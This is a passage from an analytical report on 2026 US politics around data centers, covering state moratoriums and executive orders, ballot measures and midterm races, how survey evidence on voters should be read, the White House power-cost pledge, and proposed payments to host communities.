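Towns can therefore keep approving data centers during the pause, and a project that needs no state environmental permit may be able to go ahead.

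The moratorium ends when the Department of Public Service, which oversees utilities, submits a final environmental impact statement and its findings. Most such statements examine a single project, but this one must cover the whole industry, including its energy and water use, air pollution, noise and effects on disadvantaged communities. Before then, the department must take public comments and hold a hearing. The moratorium would last 18 months if this process takes that long.

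Hochul's order also started work on longer-term rules. It gave state officials 60 days to write a guide for towns that negotiate with developers over local hiring, infrastructure and other benefits. The Department of Public Service must consider measures, such as upfront payments and an insurance pool, to protect other customers from the cost of serving data centers. According to the order, nearly 12 GW of data centers were waiting for a grid connection in May 2026, more than 8 GW of which had joined the queue in 2025.

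The state legislature had passed a broader bill, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, on June 4. The vote was 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly, according to ION Analytics. The bill would place a one-year moratorium on state environmental permits for new data centers of 20 MW or more, require public hearings on individual projects, and set renewable-energy and labor rules for data centers of 5 MW or more.

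The lower threshold may not matter much at first. The New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* reports that 28 large data centers are waiting for a connection, with a combined demand of 9,682 MW. They average 346 MW each, far above a threshold of either 20 or 50 MW.

The order is stricter than the bill in one respect. The bill exempts projects that have started construction, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor's Approval*. The order does not, so it could delay a half-built campus that still needs a state permit.

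Hochul had not acted on the bill as of September 2 (Hughes, 2026, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*).

### Texas and Pennsylvania

On August 3, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, told the state's utility commission and its main grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data center seeking a connection to the grid. They must finish the audit before any project moves forward, and will deny a connection to projects that don't meet their requirements, according to *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026).

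Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026) describes the directive as a pause on approvals during the audit. The directive concerns grid connections, so a data center that runs entirely on its own gas plant may not need to wait. That is a large gap in Texas, where developers have plenty of gas. But Texas has many more planned data centers than New York, so even a short pause there could delay more projects.

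Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, chose new rules over a pause. His executive order changes how the state authorizes data centers and adds restrictions on their development. He called these the "strictest guardrails in the nation", according to McGuireWoods.

A governor can issue an order like these in a day without the legislature's approval. The next governor can usually withdraw it just as quickly, so it offers weaker protection than a law.

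### How many states have considered a moratorium

A memo from the North Dakota Legislature cites a count by the National Conference of State Legislatures, which found moratorium bills in 15 states during the 2025–26 session. McGuireWoods also gave at least 15 in August. Three legislatures passed one:

| State | Legislature | Governor | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maine | Passed a bill in April | Vetoed it | Override failed |
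| Vermont | Passed a bill | Vetoed it | Override failed |
| New York | Passed a bill in June | Issued a narrower order in July | Order in force; bill undecided in early September |

Maine's bill would have made it the first state to freeze approvals for large data centers. The freeze would have applied to those of more than 20 MW until October 2027, while a council studied their effects. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed the bill on April 24 because it would have disrupted jobs at a project already under way, according to Reuters' *Factbox-A dozen US states weigh data center curbs; Maine governor vetoes bill* (2026). Mills supported a moratorium in principle but wanted an exemption for that project. In Vermont, Governor Phil Scott, a Republican, argued that the state's existing rules were enough.

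In early August, Aton (2026) reported in *Coming to a county near you* that governors and lawmakers in other states were hesitant to copy New York's order, although by then most states had at least one city or county with its own pause.

Legislatures have changed direction more clearly on incentives. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) compared two sets of mostly state bills. Of the 308 bills collected over several years up to the summer of 2025, about 98 (32%) created or increased incentives for data centers. Of the 473 bills for the 2026 sessions, about 54 (11%) did, and some of those rewarded developers for reducing harm, for example by using nuclear power.

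Bernard tracks the bills for Halt the Harm Network, an environmental justice group, but anyone can check the count against public records. The count covers proposed bills, most of which never become law. In 2025, states enacted just over 40 of the more than 200 data center bills introduced, by McGuireWoods' count.

### Congress

In September 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill that, according to Politico, would have asked states to consider measures to keep data centers from raising other customers' electricity bills. The bill then failed in the Senate.

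Congress has used this approach before because states regulate household electricity rates. The Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 requires state commissions to consider certain policies but lets them reject those policies. States could already protect ratepayers without the new bill. Ohio had approved its large-load tariff for AEP Ohio more than a year earlier. The legislation might have pushed slower states to hold hearings, but it would not have lowered electric bills by itself.

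Politico reports that Republican incumbents in Congress, including Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, backed it in response to public anger over energy costs.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont went much further in December 2025 and called for a national moratorium on new AI data centers. President Trump wants more of them built, so Congress would probably need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto and enact a moratorium before 2029.

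### Politicians who changed their position

Husted had been one of the industry's strongest supporters in Ohio, and that record became a problem for him in the 2026 Senate race. His Democratic opponent, Sherrod Brown, ran ads calling him "the face of data centers in Ohio". In August, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators, warned the industry that Husted could lose the seat over the issue. The committee wrote that campaigns "cannot fix the toxic brand of an entire segment of the economy", as Desjardins and Anderson report in *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*.

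Abbott changed course more sharply. In 2025 he promised that Texas would be a global center for Google's AI data centers, but by August 2026 he was saying that developers had failed to work with state and local governments and had "dug their own graves". The Democratic candidate for governor, Gina Hinojosa, called the reversal an election-time ploy.

In Michigan, the Republican Senate candidate, Mike Rogers, came out in August for a "pause" on data center construction.

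Democrats also became less supportive of data centers. Shapiro had generally supported them until the Republican candidate for governor attacked that position, according to Brookings. By August, Shapiro was telling voters who didn't want "reckless" data centers near them, "I hear you." Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois had also praised data centers but then became more critical.

Some Republicans kept to Trump's position. Byron Donalds, the party's candidate for governor of Florida, rejected a yearlong moratorium and argued that the state could enjoy the economic benefits while lawmakers dealt with voters' concerns.

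The Washington Post analyzed what candidates wrote online between 2024 and 2026 and found that both parties had turned from mostly positive to mostly negative about data centers. Brookings' summary describes Republicans as the more negative party. But Clara Ence Morse, a Post reporter on the subject, told PBS in late August that Republicans had only just become more negative than positive, after Democrats had done so. She also found no settled party line on AI policy, whereas a candidate's party usually predicts their position on abortion or immigration.

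### What voters told Politico about candidates

In its October survey, Politico asked people how a candidate's position on a local data center would affect their support:

| Candidate | Opposes a local data center: more likely to support | Supports a local data center: less likely to support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democrat | 47% | 39% |
| Republican | 36% | 41% |

Supporting a data center hurts candidates of both parties about equally, but opposing one helps Democrats more than Republicans. Party loyalty may explain part of this difference. Most Democrats oppose data centers, and a loyal Democrat can easily say that opposition makes a Democratic candidate more appealing but may not consider voting for a Republican, whatever the candidate thinks of data centers.

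These answers don't show how people would vote. Many of the 47% would have voted for the Democrat anyway. The question also isolates one issue, which voters would weigh against everything else they know about the candidates. And 46% couldn't say where their own House candidate stood on it.

Respondents increasingly saw a difference between the parties on data centers. Nearly half said Republicans were the party most eager to build them, up from 38% in January, and 44% said Democrats were the party that would stop local ones.

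### Campaign ads and industry money

By late October, 579 ads mentioning data centers had aired in competitive House, Senate and governor's races, according to Politico's analysis of data from the tracking firm AdImpact. Democrats ran almost 80% of them, or about 460. Nearly all of the 579 ads portrayed data centers negatively, so most of the roughly 120 from Republicans and others must have done so too.

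The figure is the number of ads, not spending or viewers, so an ad that ran for one weekend in a small market may count as much as one that Ohioans saw every evening for a month.

AI companies and investors also spent on the elections. Leading the Future, a political action committee (PAC), has backing from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that the PAC's network spent millions of dollars on races from South Carolina to Arizona and achieved little. One of its affiliates, Build American AI, spent heavily in Ohio.

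### The local ballot measures

*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) counts 47 local measures on November 3. The side that wanted to restrict data centers won 46 of them and took 73% of about 260,000 votes. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for the election reference site Ballotpedia, counts 40 wins out of 41. Much of the difference seems to come from Maine, where Lundry counted seven moratoriums and Bonatesta three. Both counts include the same single loss.

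Lundry grouped the results by type of measure:

| Type of measure | Number | Average share for restriction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advisory votes on whether to allow data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratoriums | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a certain size | 14 | 71% |
| Rules for approving large developments | 5 | 51% |
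| Financial guarantee for projects with tax breaks | 1 | 87% |

Voters rejected all 13 measures in which a yes vote meant allowing a data center and passed 33 of the 34 in which a yes vote meant a restriction. They favored restrictions whether that required a yes or a no, so the fact that voters sometimes reject measures they don't understand can't explain the results.

In February, the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for data centers. Residents collected enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the ballot. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80% of voters still chose to overturn the rezonings. A similar share of voters in Ashville, Ohio, rejected their village's terms for negotiating with the company EdgeConneX over two data centers and a gas plant.

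Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 MW, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Larger places voted much as villages did. In Alhambra, a California city of about 80,000, 83% of the votes counted by November 8 were for keeping a ban. In Morgan County, Illinois, 88% of more than 10,000 voters favored restrictions.

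The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75% of 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing before approval of a large industrial project. The rule covered more than data centers, so the result doesn't clearly show support for them. Voters in Sprigg Township, Ohio, passed another general rule with only 53% of the vote. It introduced zoning, which the township needed in order to influence plans for a data center on the site of a former power plant.

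Lundry concludes that people vote against a data center they can picture but are less certain about a procedure. That is plausible, and some rural voters dislike zoning for reasons unrelated to data centers. But the comparison is between different towns and includes only five of these rules. Towns with a specific project on the ballot had usually been fighting over it for months, so they might have voted heavily for any kind of restriction.

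Ten of the 47 votes were advisory and changed no law. Bonatesta counted six local measures earlier in 2026, all of which also favored limits, and three more due in December: two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota.

### Races for state and federal office

Democrats who had campaigned against data centers or for stricter rules won several of the most prominent races:

| Race | Winner | Position on data centers |
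| --- | --- | --- |
| Governor of Texas | Gina Hinojosa | Halt new approvals until the legislature can pass restrictions |
| Governor of Georgia | Keisha Lance Bottoms | Pause construction statewide |
| Governor of Maine | Hannah Pingree | Pause construction |
| Senator from Ohio | Sherrod Brown | Attacked Husted's support for the industry |
| Senator from Texas | James Talarico | End the state's sales-tax exemption |
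| Senator from Michigan | Abdul El-Sayed | Supported a local moratorium and federal regulation |

PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) adds Ohio's next governor, Amy Acton, to the Democrats whose platforms took a hard line on the industry. Republicans had held the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia for many years, and all three states have a lot of data center construction.

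The races offer different amounts of evidence about how data centers affected votes. Ohio's Senate race gave voters a clear contrast, since Husted had promoted data centers and Brown made that a main theme of his campaign. In Michigan, Rogers also wanted a pause, so a voter who cared only about stopping data centers had less reason to choose El-Sayed, who won anyway. Texas falls in between, because Abbott had already paused approvals but Hinojosa could point to Abbott's years of support for the industry.

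Some Texans linked data centers to older complaints about state spending. Matthew Rodriguez, a community organizer in El Paso, told Ruddock that data centers "felt like kicking rural Texas while they were down." He said rural residents saw schools closing while data centers received billions.

Georgia is also the clearest example of voters changing who regulates the industry. Democrats won two of the five seats on its Public Service Commission in 2025, after campaigns in which data centers' effect on electricity bills was a major issue. In November 2026 they won a third seat and took control of the commission for the first time since 1996. The change in control could affect data centers more directly than a Senate race.

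The new governors may have trouble turning their promises into laws. Democrats won the Texas House, but the state Senate stayed Republican, so Hinojosa will need Republican votes for any restrictions that require legislation. An executive order may be easier, as it was for Hochul and Abbott.

### Did data centers decide the election?

Rasmussen Reports wrote after the vote that opposition to data centers had "a huge impact" on the election. But the November poll published with that statement measured people's views of a local data center, not whether those views changed their vote.

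Several surveys asked voters about the connection directly. Lundry compares three of them:

| Survey | What it measured | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centers as a factor in the vote for Congress | 23% crucial, 33% major |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers as a factor | About 25% crucial |
| TrueDot | Influence of candidates' positions, asked directly | 57% "a lot" or "some" |
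| TrueDot | Influence of candidates' positions, after a yes-or-no question | 33% reported any influence |
| TrueDot | The most important issue in the vote | 3% chose data centers |

Almost the same share of respondents called the issue crucial in the NBC and AP polls. Adding NBC's "major" answers to its "crucial" ones gives 56%, more than twice AP's figure. NBC also asked about AI and data centers together, so some respondents in that 56% may have been thinking of jobs or chatbots.

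Voters could call any number of issues a major factor, and 56% said data centers were one. Many issues ranked higher, including government corruption (90%), the cost of living (89%), the war in Iran (74%) and immigration enforcement (73%). Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) relies on the 56% figure to describe data centers as "a top issue" for a majority of voters. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also calls them a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most crucial issue.

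TrueDot's survey of 1,952 registered voters shows how much the wording of such questions matters. Half the respondents, chosen at random, were asked how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". The other half were first asked whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33% said yes. With about 976 people in each half, the margin of sampling error on the 24-point difference is a little over four points.

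OpenAI paid for the survey and has an interest in a finding that few votes depended on data centers, which is a reason for caution about the 3%. That figure also depends on which 14 other issues TrueDot listed. The experiment is harder to dismiss because it used random assignment, but neither version necessarily gives the true figure. Asking directly encourages people to say that every issue mattered somewhat, while a yes-or-no question makes it easy to answer no and move on.

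People also can't reliably say what caused their own vote. Someone who has voted Democratic for 30 years and hates data centers may sincerely call them a crucial factor, even though the vote was never in doubt. CBS found that most voters who opposed a local data center backed Democrats, but this would be true even if the issue had changed no votes, because 87% of Democrats opposed one, compared with 62% of Republicans.

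Many opponents voted for Republicans. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, which Trapnell cites, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centers. Husted lost to Brown by about five points, so he won roughly 47% of the vote. If voters had the same views as the people polled, at least 18% of voters (71 + 47 − 100) both wanted a temporary ban and voted for Husted, which is more than a third of his supporters.

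The national trend also makes the effect hard to isolate. Bonatesta reported that by the afternoon of November 5, Democrats had gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures and increased their numbers in 54 chambers, while Republicans had not gained in any. A swing that broad would have helped Democratic candidates who opposed data centers, as well as those who supported them, even if voters had no interest in the subject.

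Still, an issue that sways only a few people can decide a close race. Suppose data centers decided the votes of 3% of the electorate, all of whom voted Democratic but would otherwise have split evenly between the parties. Half of them, 1.5% of voters, would have switched from Republican to Democrat, which would move the margin by three points because each switch takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other. That would not be enough to explain Brown's win. But Ohio had far more data center ads and ballot measures than most of the country, so the issue may well have decided more than 3% of votes there.

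Advocates on the winning side argue more strongly that the issue helped Democrats. The campaign group Climate Power says a Hart Research exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among voters in competitive areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, published by Talking Points Memo (2026), makes the argument in its title. But a party can lead on an issue without gaining many votes from it. The gain depends on how many people would have voted differently if the candidates had agreed on data centers.

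Lundry instead says that voters were angry about the cost of living and data centers were something they could vote against. Higher electricity bills were the most common main worry about data centers among TrueDot's respondents, but only 23% chose them, while 15% chose harm from AI and another 15% chose strain on the grid. In the same survey, 28% said politicians not listening affected their vote, compared with 23% who cited the data centers themselves. The cost of living was a bigger issue in the election, but opposition to data centers wasn't only about bills.

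A better test would be whether Democrats gained more in counties with a disputed project than in similar counties without one, as they should have if data centers changed many votes. Precinct results would allow an even closer comparison, between neighborhoods beside a proposed site and those a few miles away.

Until someone does that, "huge impact" is a fair description of the local ballot measures and of how candidates campaigned, but the evidence doesn't support applying it to who won office. Opposition to data centers probably helped Democrats, and it may have mattered most in Ohio, Texas and Georgia, but no survey or result so far shows that it decided a statewide race.

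## How companies and the White House have answered

In March 2026, the White House got seven technology companies to promise to pay for their own power, months before voters rejected data centers in dozens of local ballot measures. By October, President Trump was telling developers to pay the communities around their data centers too.

### The case for building

The administration's main argument for data centers is competition with China. Officials describe winning the AI race as a matter of national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026). The Data Center Coalition (2026), the industry's trade group, makes a similar argument to local governments in a handout on how data centers support defense and intelligence work.

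Daniel Castro, the president of ITIF, compares data centers to the highways that made cars useful. He argues that blocking them may save some land in the short term but would leave the country with less investment, fewer opportunities and less ability to compete.

Supporters also point to economic growth. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, says data center construction is raising wages and creating blue-collar jobs. Labor unions have generally been more favorable than the public for the same reason, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). CSIS's *Powering Innovation* adds that computing helps scientific research and productivity throughout the economy. Developers receive only part of that benefit, so they may build less than the country needs if left to themselves.

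Loudoun County, Virginia, is the usual example of local revenue from data centers. A county official named Rizer said data centers save the average homeowner about $3,800 a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Loudoun County's commercial tax base initiative*. Homeowners save that much only if they would otherwise have paid for the same services. Chamber of Progress, a think tank funded by the technology industry, expects the county to collect $1.3 billion from data centers in 2027, the Henrico Citizen reports.

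Supporters also warn that if a town refuses a data center, another town will get these benefits instead. Trump wrote that the only reason to refuse is wanting to be "backwards and poor". The warning is somewhat persuasive in the PJM region, where a town that refuses may still share the cost of data centers elsewhere.

The argument about China has persuaded few people outside Trump's supporters. Mike Noble, founder of the polling firm Noble Predictive Insights, said it failed to persuade people in a June poll. Among Kamala Harris voters, 63% said data centers weren't worth the strain, while 19% said competing with China was most important. Trump voters were almost evenly divided, with 44% saying data centers weren't worth the strain and 41% saying competition with China was most important.

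*The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) describes a University of Virginia experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. Data centers were the only one of the four that people expected to bring more benefits farther from home, with little for their own area and the most for the country as a whole. Telling such residents that America needs data centers may only confirm their belief that other people will benefit.

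### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House on March 4, 2026. The American Public Power Association, MeriTalk and Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* describe its terms. The companies promised to:

- build, bring or buy enough "new or otherwise additive" power to meet their data centers' needs
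- pay for the grid upgrades needed to connect their data centers, without passing the cost on to other customers
- negotiate separate electricity rates with utilities and states, and pay for the power and equipment even if they don't end up using the power
- add capacity to the grid that also serves the public

The third promise resembles the minimum payment in a large-load tariff. But a utility can collect what a customer owes under a tariff, while the pledge is not legally binding, as TechSpot points out. The White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) names no agency to check whether the companies keep their promises and no penalty if they don't. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said the signers had made themselves accountable to the president and the American people. Trump can pressure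 a company that breaks a promise, but the pledge gives households no right to compensation if their bills rise.

Juan Londoño of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which campaigns for lower taxes and less regulation, praised the pledge's "voluntary nature". Companies can choose between investing in new power plants, paying for grid upgrades and negotiating rates with utilities, which could save money where a utility already has spare capacity.

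In October, Trump wrote that large new data centers "are mandated by me to make their own electricity", according to Reuters' *Trump says companies should pay 'dividend' to communities* (2026). His wording is stricter than the pledge, which also lets companies buy power from others. Politico described the agreements as voluntary the same month.

The pledge also covers only the companies that signed it. Anthropic hasn't signed, although it is among the largest buyers of power from plants built beside data centers. Developers that build data centers to rent out, such as Equinix and QTS, haven't signed either.

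A company that keeps its promises could still raise other people's electricity bills through PJM's capacity auction, unless it adds enough new supply by the time PJM counts the company's demand.

### What has happened since the pledge

At the signing, SpaceX president Gwynne Shotwell said xAI would develop 1.2 GW of power as the main source for its supercomputer and do the same for every additional data center. That month, Mississippi approved 41 gas turbines for xAI's Southaven plant. Generating power on site may protect other electricity customers from some costs, but people near Southaven now live with the turbines' noise and exhaust.

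Developers kept announcing power plants beside data centers after the pledge, but many would have wanted the plants anyway to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

The pledge's effect on electricity bills is harder to see. US electricity prices rose 6.1% in the year to April, nearly twice as fast as overall inflation, but most of that year came before the pledge. A fair test would compare, over several years, the bills of customers whose utilities serve the seven companies with those of similar customers elsewhere.

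In October, seven months after the pledge was signed, the Department of Energy was still urging PJM to make large new users pay for the infrastructure they need. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio said at the signing that the pledge "solves the problem the people were worried about". He also introduced a bill in 2026 that would require data centers to cover the electricity and water costs they add.

### Promises about water, jobs and taxes

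OpenAI's Brad Lightcap said the company would pay its own way on energy so that it doesn't raise local residents' bills. Oracle made a similar promise and also promised to hire locally and protect local water. Neither statement includes a number, such as a limit on daily water use or a minimum number of local workers, so residents would have trouble showing that either company had broken its promise.

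Local agreements can be more specific. Saline Township's settlement limits noise and water consumption at the data center that Oracle will use, and the township can go to court if the developer exceeds those limits.

Companies haven't always taken residents' concerns seriously. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called worries about water "fake," according to TechSpot. Dawn Vogel, a Republican county supervisor who supported a local moratorium, responded to the industry's general case for data centers by saying that data is no use to people who have nothing to drink.

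Companies that sign the White House pledge promise to cover their own electricity costs, but its main terms don't cover taxes, so signers can still ask communities to give up tax revenue. Oracle won a partial property-tax abatement for the Saline Township campus four months after signing.

States can attach conditions to the help they offer. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania said companies that want the state's full support must meet standards on energy costs, clean power, transparency and community impact, according to the think tank Third Way. A company that doesn't meet them would lose that full support, but it could still build without the state's help.

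### Advertising and political spending

AI investors' political spending achieved little in the 2026 elections, and nearly all campaign ads about data centers were negative. The Data Center Coalition makes its case in newspaper opinion pieces and shares positive community stories on LinkedIn.

Some supporters of data centers blame outside money for the opposition. In April, the American Energy Institute said foreign billionaires had given more than $39 million to the movement against AI data centers. Such funding could help pay for organizers and lawyers, but it doesn't explain why most Americans in random-sample surveys oppose a data center near them.

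### Trump's call for a "dividend"

On October 21, Trump urged developers to "MAKE DEALS" with the towns that host them, according to The News International's *Trump calls for data center dividend for local communities* (2026). He said companies should pay a "dividend" to the community, individual residents or both. The day before, he had suggested to reporters that the money could go to residents or local teachers.

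In a post calling for data center developers to pay host communities, Trump claimed to have seen "highly unpopular" data centers become "extremely popular when a financial deal is struck". The post didn't identify any of these data centers, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Data Center Developers to Pay Host Communities* (2026). It also didn't specify an amount, a source of funding, a timetable or rules on who would qualify. The proposal doesn't require developers to pay.

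AI companies were already discussing ways to share their wealth. Days earlier, Anthropic had committed 5% of its shares to a fund for the "public good", and Elon Musk had promised one SpaceX share to "every kid in America". As Reuters described them, neither plan offers anything extra to people who live beside a data center.

Some evidence suggests that local payments could help. In a Third Way focus group, most supporters of data centers saw them as a "necessary evil", and one wanted the companies to share their earnings with communities. Cole found that people's willingness to accept a facility depended largely on whether they expected it to benefit their town or city. A third of the people asked about a warehouse mentioned jobs without being prompted, and all of those comments were positive. Only 15% of those asked about a data center mentioned jobs, and a fifth of those comments were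 skeptical. These shares are based on only about 200 respondents per facility.

But people must also believe the offer, and respondents rated data center developers as the most opportunistic of the four kinds of builder, meaning the most willing to break promises or hurt a community to get ahead. Payments also don't address objections to AI itself. Maura Austin, one of the Virginia researchers, thinks people are "channeling" a wider resistance into data centers (Kutner 2026, *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers*).

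### How much money people say they would want

In its June survey of more than 3,200 adults, the National Security Institute at the University of Virginia asked the 2,642 who didn't support a local data center to imagine a technology company negotiating a deal with their local government that would give every resident a one-time tax rebate. Respondents said how large the rebate would have to be for them to support the project.

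The median answer was $10,000, so about half would accept that much or less. Another 22% would require more than $1 million. The median rose with household income, from $10,000 for those earning less than $75,000 a year to $50,000 for those earning more than $150,000, so equal payments would win over a larger share of poorer residents than richer ones.

About 83% of the sample didn't support a data center. If half of them changed their minds for $10,000, support would rise from 17% to about 58%. About 18% of all adults would still want more than $1 million, roughly the same share as supported a data center without payment. The 58% figure would be lower if the institute excluded people who refused any amount when it calculated the median.

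A developer would probably have to pay supporters too, because a tax rebate goes to everyone. The institute estimates that paying $10,000 to each resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million. That is about 0.6% of the estimated $43 billion cost of the Saline Township campus, but more than half of the $427 million cost of the data center that Amazon abandoned in Virginia.

### Why the answers may not predict behavior

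Nobody in the survey had to live beside a data center or give up any money. People who would never agree to one could enter a very large number instead of refusing, and people who wanted a good deal could ask for more than they would accept.

An unsigned analysis, *Data Center Public Sentiment*, reports some strange answers from what appears to be an early part of the same survey, with 2,523 responses. One strong opponent asked for minus $1. The largest answer was a 1 followed by 308 zeros, close to the largest number that ordinary software can store. Even after the analysis removed 141 answers above $1 billion, the average was about $21 million, while the median was $2,500 with supporters counted as $0. The median is much more useful because a few absurd answers barely affect it, but it doesn't distinguish real prices from protest answers.

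Real offers also involve a particular company, site and set of neighbors. A rebate that sounds reasonable in a questionnaire may feel like a bribe when it comes from a developer seeking approval. Residents may learn about costs they hadn't considered. The national study of hyperscale data centers and house prices estimated a loss of about $27,000 on a $400,000 home, far more than the median payment.

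The answers could also be too high. The survey asked what it would take for people to support a data center, but a developer may only need them to stop objecting, which could cost less.

The institute ran a separate experiment on which community investments people prefer. According to its National Security Institute overview from October, researchers randomly assigned people to four conditions and measured their opinions before and after. The overview doesn't give the result, so it doesn't show whether a community would prefer, for example, a new school building to a cash payment. The investments were also hypothetical, so the experiment has some of the same limits as the question about rebates.

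### What happened when companies offered money

Actual offers are a better test of Trump's claim. Hoplamazian (2026), in *Want an animal shelter?*, describes several:

| Place | Payment or offer | Local response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saline, Michigan | $10 million from OpenAI, Oracle and other companies for a recreation center | Some residents are still trying to stop the project |
| Hazle Township, Pennsylvania | $10,000 per household from NorthPoint if it can build a data center for Amazon | Some residents call it a bribe |
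| Osage County, Oklahoma | $250,000 from Google for a volunteer fire department | The department refused |
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | $20 million from developers for community development funds | Not reported |
| Richland Parish, Louisiana | $50,000 bonuses from Meta for teachers | Not reported |
| Ellis County, Texas | $15 million from Compass Datacenters for an animal shelter | Not reported |
| St. Louis, Missouri | About $15 million from a developer for public Wi-Fi and other projects | Not reported |

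The payment to Saline came too late to affect the data center's approval. Saline is a separate city near Saline Township, which had already settled its lawsuit with the developer. Mayor Brian Marl gave the companies a tour of the recreation center, and they called with the offer on the Friday before groundbreaking. Marl doesn't think the money was "game-changing locally" for public opinion of the data center.

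Hazle Township's offer matches the median in the Virginia survey, but it is per household rather than per resident, so a family of four would get $2,500 per person. Residents' complaints about bribery show that an amount many people would accept in a survey can still cause offense, though those complaints don't show how most of the township feels.

In Osage County, the fire department turned down an offer worth more than its annual budget because of the community's concerns. Google had also offered the county a few hundred thousand dollars a year in place of taxes, according to County Commissioner Steve Talburt. When the commissioners objected, the company left the county out of the tax agreement. A contractor for Google later offered extra money for schools or infrastructure, but Talburt declined, saying, "It's not going to make it right."

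The most favorable example is Ellendale, North Dakota, a town of 1,100 people where Applied Digital is building a data center. Mayor Don Flaherty expects the town's tax base to grow from $3.5 million to $37 million within three years, and the town plans to improve its senior center and ambulance hall. Residents are also saving money on electricity as their utility sells more power. But some rents have doubled, heavy trucks have damaged the roads, and there is a constant hum at the edge of town.

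Flaherty believes the benefits outweigh the worries. But what happened in Ellendale doesn't confirm Trump's claim, because the mayor didn't formally negotiate a deal and one official's opinion can't show whether the project became more popular. The gains came mainly from taxes and electricity sales.

None of these cases shows an unpopular data center becoming "extremely popular" after a payment, so Trump's claim lacks a clear example. On the present evidence, money may make some people more willing to accept a data center. The cases don't prove that payments never work, since most of the evidence comes from officials and vocal residents. A proper test would survey a community before and after an offer and compare it with a similar community that received no offer.

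### Making a payment enforceable

Informal donations aren't always legally enforceable, according to Daniel Metzger of Columbia University's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law. Anti-bribery laws also make it difficult for a local government to accept money explicitly in exchange for approving a project. This limits the kind of deal Trump recommends. An agreement is legally safer when it addresses the project's likely harms, for example by limiting water use or making the developer pay for the emergency services the project will need.

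A community benefits agreement can put such terms in a binding contract. FAS's *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements* found only one data center agreement that both sides had signed and made public at the time. In it, developers of two campuses in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, promised to use only clean energy, hire locally, report every year and pay the $20 million. The agreement also covers water use and noise.

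Even a signed contract can be hard for a small town to enforce against a company with more money and lawyers. Devashree Saha of the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, said the evidence is mixed on whether these agreements improve outcomes. Payments can also stop if the company goes bankrupt or sells the data center. A town can reduce that risk by collecting the money before construction, requiring collateral, and making the contract binding on any new owner.
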